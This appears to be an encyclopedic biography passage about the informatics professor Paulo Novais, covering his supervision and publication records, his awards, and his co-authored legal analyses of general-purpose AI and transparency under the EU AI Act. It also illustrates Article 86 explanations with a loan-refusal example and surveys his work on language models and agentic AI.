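He has been a member of the School of Engineering's council since 2017, and he was on the board of UM-Cidades, a university platform, from 2019 to the start of 2022. In 2026 he joined Dalila Durães and Rui Lima in the working group for Minho's guide to using AI in teaching, as Centro ALGORITMI (2026) reported in May.

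### Doctoral students and publications

In March 2026, Novais's CV listed 26 completed doctorates and 153 master's degrees under his supervision, although its breakdown of four international and 20 national doctorates adds up to 24. By July, his Algoritmi profile listed 28 doctorates, four international and 24 national, and 171 master's degrees. Both listed 11 postdoctoral researchers and eight doctorates in progress. By the profile's count, Novais has supervised one more doctorate than Neves.

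His publication totals differ much more. The CV and home page give "over 450" peer-reviewed books, book chapters, journal articles, and conference and workshop papers. The Algoritmi profile lists 770 publications, but these are database entries, and some works appear more than once. A 2026 article on theology and language models appears twice under the same title, and a paper on reducing bias in data appears as both a preprint and a journal article. The list also contains editor's notes.

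Both the CV and the profile also mislabel many conference papers as books, because the publisher issued the proceedings in a book series. Counting his books from these lists would therefore give far too high a total. "Over 450" is a better guide to the number of separate peer-reviewed works, although it is a rounded minimum and may be some years old.

Neither total measures influence. Stanford University and the publisher Elsevier list the most cited 2 per cent of scientists in the preceding year, which provides a partial check. ALGORITMI names seven of its researchers as being on the 2025 list, and Novais is not among them. But a single year's citations are a narrow measure, and they do not reflect the training of students or the running of a national consortium.

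### Awards

IBERAMIA gave Novais its Career Recognition Award in November 2022, at its conference in Cartagena de Indias, Colombia. In 2024 he received the Guimarães medal.

The Algoritmi profile also lists 11 prizes for papers between 2009 and 2023, two of them for student papers. Six came from PAAMS, ISAmI and DCAI, a conference on distributed computing. Novais has helped chair all three series, but the profile does not show whether he had a role in the years the papers won. Each prize recognises one paper and all its authors, whereas the IBERAMIA award recognised his whole career.

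### Post in December 2026

As of December 2026, Novais is a full professor in the Department of Informatics at the University of Minho. He also heads ISLab and coordinates LASI, the two research posts his profile still listed in July.

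## Writing on AI regulation, transparency and language models, 2017 to 2026

In 2017 and 2018 Novais led a project on regulating algorithms. He and the jurist Pedro Freitas wrote "AI and regulating algorithms", a report dated 30 May 2018, for a series of policy dialogues between the European Union (EU) and Brazil. He is also a key staff member of CitDig, a project at Minho's law school with funding from the EU's Jean Monnet programme. According to the university, he uses his knowledge of AI to contribute empirical reflection on the patterns of regulation that the project defines. In June 2023 ICAIL, an international conference on AI and law, took place in Braga. Novais edited its proceedings with Matthias Grabmair and Francisco Andrade, his co-author on software contracts.

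### General-purpose AI in the AI Act

In these years the EU was drafting the AI Act, its law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. A system for a sensitive purpose, such as screening job applicants, would be "high-risk", and its provider would have to meet strict requirements. This approach works for a program that only screens applicants, but works badly for a model that can write a poem or rank applicants, depending on what someone asks it to do.

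In December 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a draft that explicitly covered such general-purpose AI. *The AI Act meets general purpose AI* (Moreira, Freitas and Novais, 2023) analysed that draft. Nídia Andrade Moreira and Freitas were at the law faculty of the Universidade Católica Portuguesa in Porto. They and Novais approved of the decision to regulate general-purpose AI, because people can use it in many domains and on a large scale, but objected to how the draft did it.

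Moreira and colleagues found it unclear whether general-purpose AI was a risk category of its own or a kind of high-risk AI. They also wanted clearer rules on who is responsible for what. For example, a small firm might adapt a large company's language model to screen job applicants. Under the Commission's original proposal, as Mozilla (2022) pointed out, the small firm would take on all the provider's responsibilities, although the large company knows far more about how the model works. Moreira and colleagues called for more cooperation between the companies involved.

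Their last concern was that badly balanced exemptions could leave nobody liable for harm. The Council's draft exempted a provider that ruled out every high-risk use in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse. A large company could therefore have avoided the duties by ruling out such uses in its manual, even if a small firm ignored the manual and used the system for a high-risk purpose.

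They presented the paper in the Azores in September 2023. By then, according to the law firm CMS, the success of generative AI had made rules based only on intended use seem insufficient, and a negotiating draft of June 2023 had already added rules for "foundation models".

The final Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, gives general-purpose models their own set of rules. The strictest apply to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". The European Commission explains that the Act identifies these by a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, in training. But a general-purpose model can also count as high-risk, by itself or as a component of a high-risk system, according to *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024). The two categories therefore overlap, and people still disagree about where one ends and the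 other begins.

In mid-2026 the Commission was consulting on draft guidelines for classifying high-risk systems. The Portuguese law firm PLMJ explains that the guidelines are not binding but that supervisors will take them into account. AI companies objected that, read literally, the guidelines would make almost every general-purpose model high-risk, because such a model can do almost anything. In the blog post *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, Dantas replied that the companies had misread the draft, and that the separate rules for general-purpose models were never meant to cover models that people can readily put to high-risk uses.

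The Act requires the model's provider to give companies that build on the model information about its data and how to integrate it. Moreira, Freitas and Novais (2025), in *Towards transparent AI*, welcomed this duty because it helps interdependent companies cooperate. They added that it should last as long as systemic risk is monitored. They did not discuss AI catastrophes or alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

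The exemptions also changed, and providers of free and open-source models do not have to supply this information unless the model poses a systemic risk. A small firm that builds on such a model may therefore have to find the information it needs itself. Moreira and colleagues were worried about a similar gap in 2023.

The Act applies in stages. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. A year later the Commission gained the power to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in August 2026 in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The European Parliament adopted its position on the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, on 16 June 2026, according to the Council of the European Union (2026).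 The amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. In December 2026, the company that makes the language model already has duties under the Act, but the firm that turns it into a hiring program does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements.

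### What transparency is for

According to a biography on NAU, a Portuguese online course platform, Novais's main research aim is to design computer systems that are more sensitive to human presence, more intelligent and more trustworthy. *Towards transparent AI*, which he and his co-authors presented in September 2024, is about the legal requirements for trustworthiness.

The Act does not define transparency, so Moreira and colleagues searched it for words such as "transparent", "explain", "interpret" and "inform", and grouped the duties they found by purpose. Some duties help people use a system correctly or know that they are dealing with AI. Others let companies and authorities check that the system complies with the law. A third group requires that someone be able to justify individual decisions to both the person reviewing them and the person they affect.

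Computer scientists use the word more narrowly, calling a model transparent if a human can follow its inner workings. Logic programs like those behind Novais's early negotiating agents are transparent in this sense, because an expert can retrace each step from the facts to the conclusion. Many newer models are opaque, or "black boxes", and developers need a separate method that works backwards from the output to explain what such a model has done. These methods are part of explainable AI.

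Cecilia Panigutti and colleagues argued in 2023 that the Act does not prescribe any technical solution, and that instructions and staff training might be enough. Moreira and colleagues agree only in part. They think people can learn from documents how to use a system and whether it complies with the law, but not why it recommended a particular decision. They conclude that when a decision seriously affects someone, the provider must either use a simpler model that people can follow directly or supply a method for explaining an opaque model's output.

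Article 13 of the Act requires providers to supply information relevant to explaining a system's output, but only "where applicable". Moreira and colleagues ask legislators to clarify whether that phrase means where an explanation is technically possible or where the field of use demands one. Under the first reading, providers of the models that are hardest to explain might be exempt.

The explanation may also be wrong. A method that works backwards may pick out a factor the model never used, because that factor is correlated with one the model did use. For this reason the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that important decisions should rest on models people can interpret. Moreira and colleagues discuss Rudin's argument but at one point misstate its conclusion as a preference for opaque models when an interpretable one performs equally well.

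They take the underlying problem seriously, however, and warn that a false explanation may do more damage than no explanation. Following a proposal by Balint Gyevnar and colleagues, they suggest treating the explanation method as part of the AI system, so that regulators would have to check its quality too. This would require a way to measure how good an explanation is. They call for different measures for different purposes but do not propose any.

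They argue for explanations partly to keep people in control, since someone who understands a recommendation is better able to spot an error, decide differently or stop the system. They recognise that explanations can also weaken that control by overloading people with information or making them trust the machine too much. As one remedy, they favour giving a short, simple explanation first and a detailed one on request.

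### A refused loan

Suppose that Ana applies for a loan of €8,000. The bank's software gives her a score of 560, the bank requires 600, and it refuses. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people in her position a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Moreira and colleagues point out that "main elements" could mean several things:

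| Reading of Article 86 | What Ana would learn |
|---|---|
| The values the model used | She missed two payments, has been in her job for eight months and earns €1,500 a month |
| Their weight in her case | From a starting score of 620, the missed payments took off 50 points and her short time in the job 20, while her income added 10 |
| Their weight in the model generally | Payment history accounts for 40 per cent of the model's weighting |

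Moreira and colleagues think that explaining the individual case is generally enough, since the law must also protect trade secrets and incentives to innovate. That kind of explanation is probably also the most useful for Ana. If the missed payments were somebody else's, her score should have been 610 and she should have received the loan. If the bank's only mistake was her time in the job, removing that penalty would have brought her to 580, which is still too low. But an authority that suspects the bank of discrimination would also need the general weights to see how the model treats all applicants.

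Ana's figures are exact because her score is a simple sum. With an opaque model they would be estimates, and the explanation might attribute her score to the missed payments when it was really based on her neighbourhood. She would then contest the wrong factor.

Her right under Article 86 depends on the system being high-risk. The Act lists credit assessment as a high-risk use, but the rules for such uses have been postponed until December 2027, so the right probably has little practical effect before then. In the meantime she can use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. When Moreira and colleagues wrote their paper, lawyers still disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter in early 2025 in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It confirmed that people are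 entitled to a genuine explanation of the logic and results of automated decisions, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2026). The AI Act can still add to this protection because it also covers decisions that involve no personal data.

Novais has worked on credit refusals with Diogo Morgado Rebelo and Andrade. Their 2025 paper, *Anthropocentric AI for EU Consumer Lending*, outlines a multi-agent system for applying part of the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit. Under the directive, consumers can ask for human intervention, including an explanation and a review of the decision, when a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The design adds a layer of software agents to explain the assessment, and combines human and machine oversight.

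They call their approach "Machine-Centred Anthropocentrism", and they acknowledge that once developers have trained and tested a model, credit analysts no longer have complete psychological control over it. An analyst who reviews Ana's refusal and cannot follow the model has to rely on the explaining layer, so a mistake in that layer would mislead both the analyst and Ana. Franke (2025) instead proposes an intermediary institution between consumers and scoring companies, with explanations as a public good. Such an institution would have less reason than the bank to defend the refusal.

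*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, explains that the high-risk rules will also require the bank to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. If the system is built on a general-purpose model, the bank will depend on its supplier for information, and the supplier on the model's provider. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that model providers may therefore have to examine some questions of equity themselves. Ana's case would then depend on companies cooperating, as Moreira and colleagues called for in 2023.

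The Algoritmi profile lists two further works by Novais on the subject: "AI-based Consumers' Creditworthiness Fate Needs EU 'Lawgorithmics' to Innovate" (2025) and a 2026 book chapter on credit refusals, "The Dawn of a XAI Road to Humachinal-Centric Justifications". XAI stands for explainable AI.

Novais has also published on fairness, including a 2024 review of bias and fairness in AI with Ruben Gonzalez-Sendino, Emilio Serrano and Javier Bajo. With José Daniel Pascual-Triana, Alberto Fernández and Francisco Herrera, he proposed reducing bias by undersampling, which means leaving some examples out of a model's training data. For instance, if past lending data contained far more approvals for one group than for another, a developer could remove some of those approvals before training.

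### Language models and agentic AI

Much of Novais's work on language models is with Francisco Marcondes. In 2023, they and José João Almeida asked in a short paper whether such models could act as compilers for a fourth generation of programming languages, translating code into instructions for a computer. The following year, with Adelino Gala and Manuel Rodrigues, they tried using ChatGPT to annotate a lexicon.

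*Natural Language Analytics with Generative Large-Language Models* (2025) is an 84-page practical guide by Marcondes, Gala, Renata Magalhães, Fernando Perez de Britto, Dalila Durães and Novais. It uses open-source models and Ollama, a tool for running them on the user's own computer. A school or clinic that runs models this way does not have to send its records to an outside company. This helps with privacy but does little for transparency in the computer scientist's sense, since someone who downloads an open model may still be unable to follow how it produced an answer.

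Marcondes, Almeida and Novais also published a 2024 article on "troll factories", organised operations that post provocative or misleading messages online. In a 2023 paper, Maria Araújo Barbosa, Marcondes and Novais studied how to word fact-checks so that more people share them.

Novais has also returned to software agents through language models. With Ricardo Barbosa and Ricardo Santos, he published a 2024 conference paper on solving complex tasks with AutoGen, a Microsoft framework in which agents based on language models exchange messages. The three also reviewed research on trust in negotiation between agents, a subject Novais had published on in 2004, and proposed a trust model for agents that work together.

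The Algoritmi profile lists *Architectures for Agentic AI* as a book from 2026. "Agentic AI" usually means systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal with little supervision. In Novais's early theory, an agent could buy printers only if its rules included a permission that a person could read. An agent based on a language model may have no such rule to inspect, which would make it harder for its owner to find out why it placed an order.

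His 2026 article in the journal *Cuestiones Teológicas* has a Portuguese title that means "Theology and LLMs: Truth, Bias and Mediation" (LLMs are large language models). The profile lists no co-authors for any entry, so this article and the book on agentic AI may each have co-authors.
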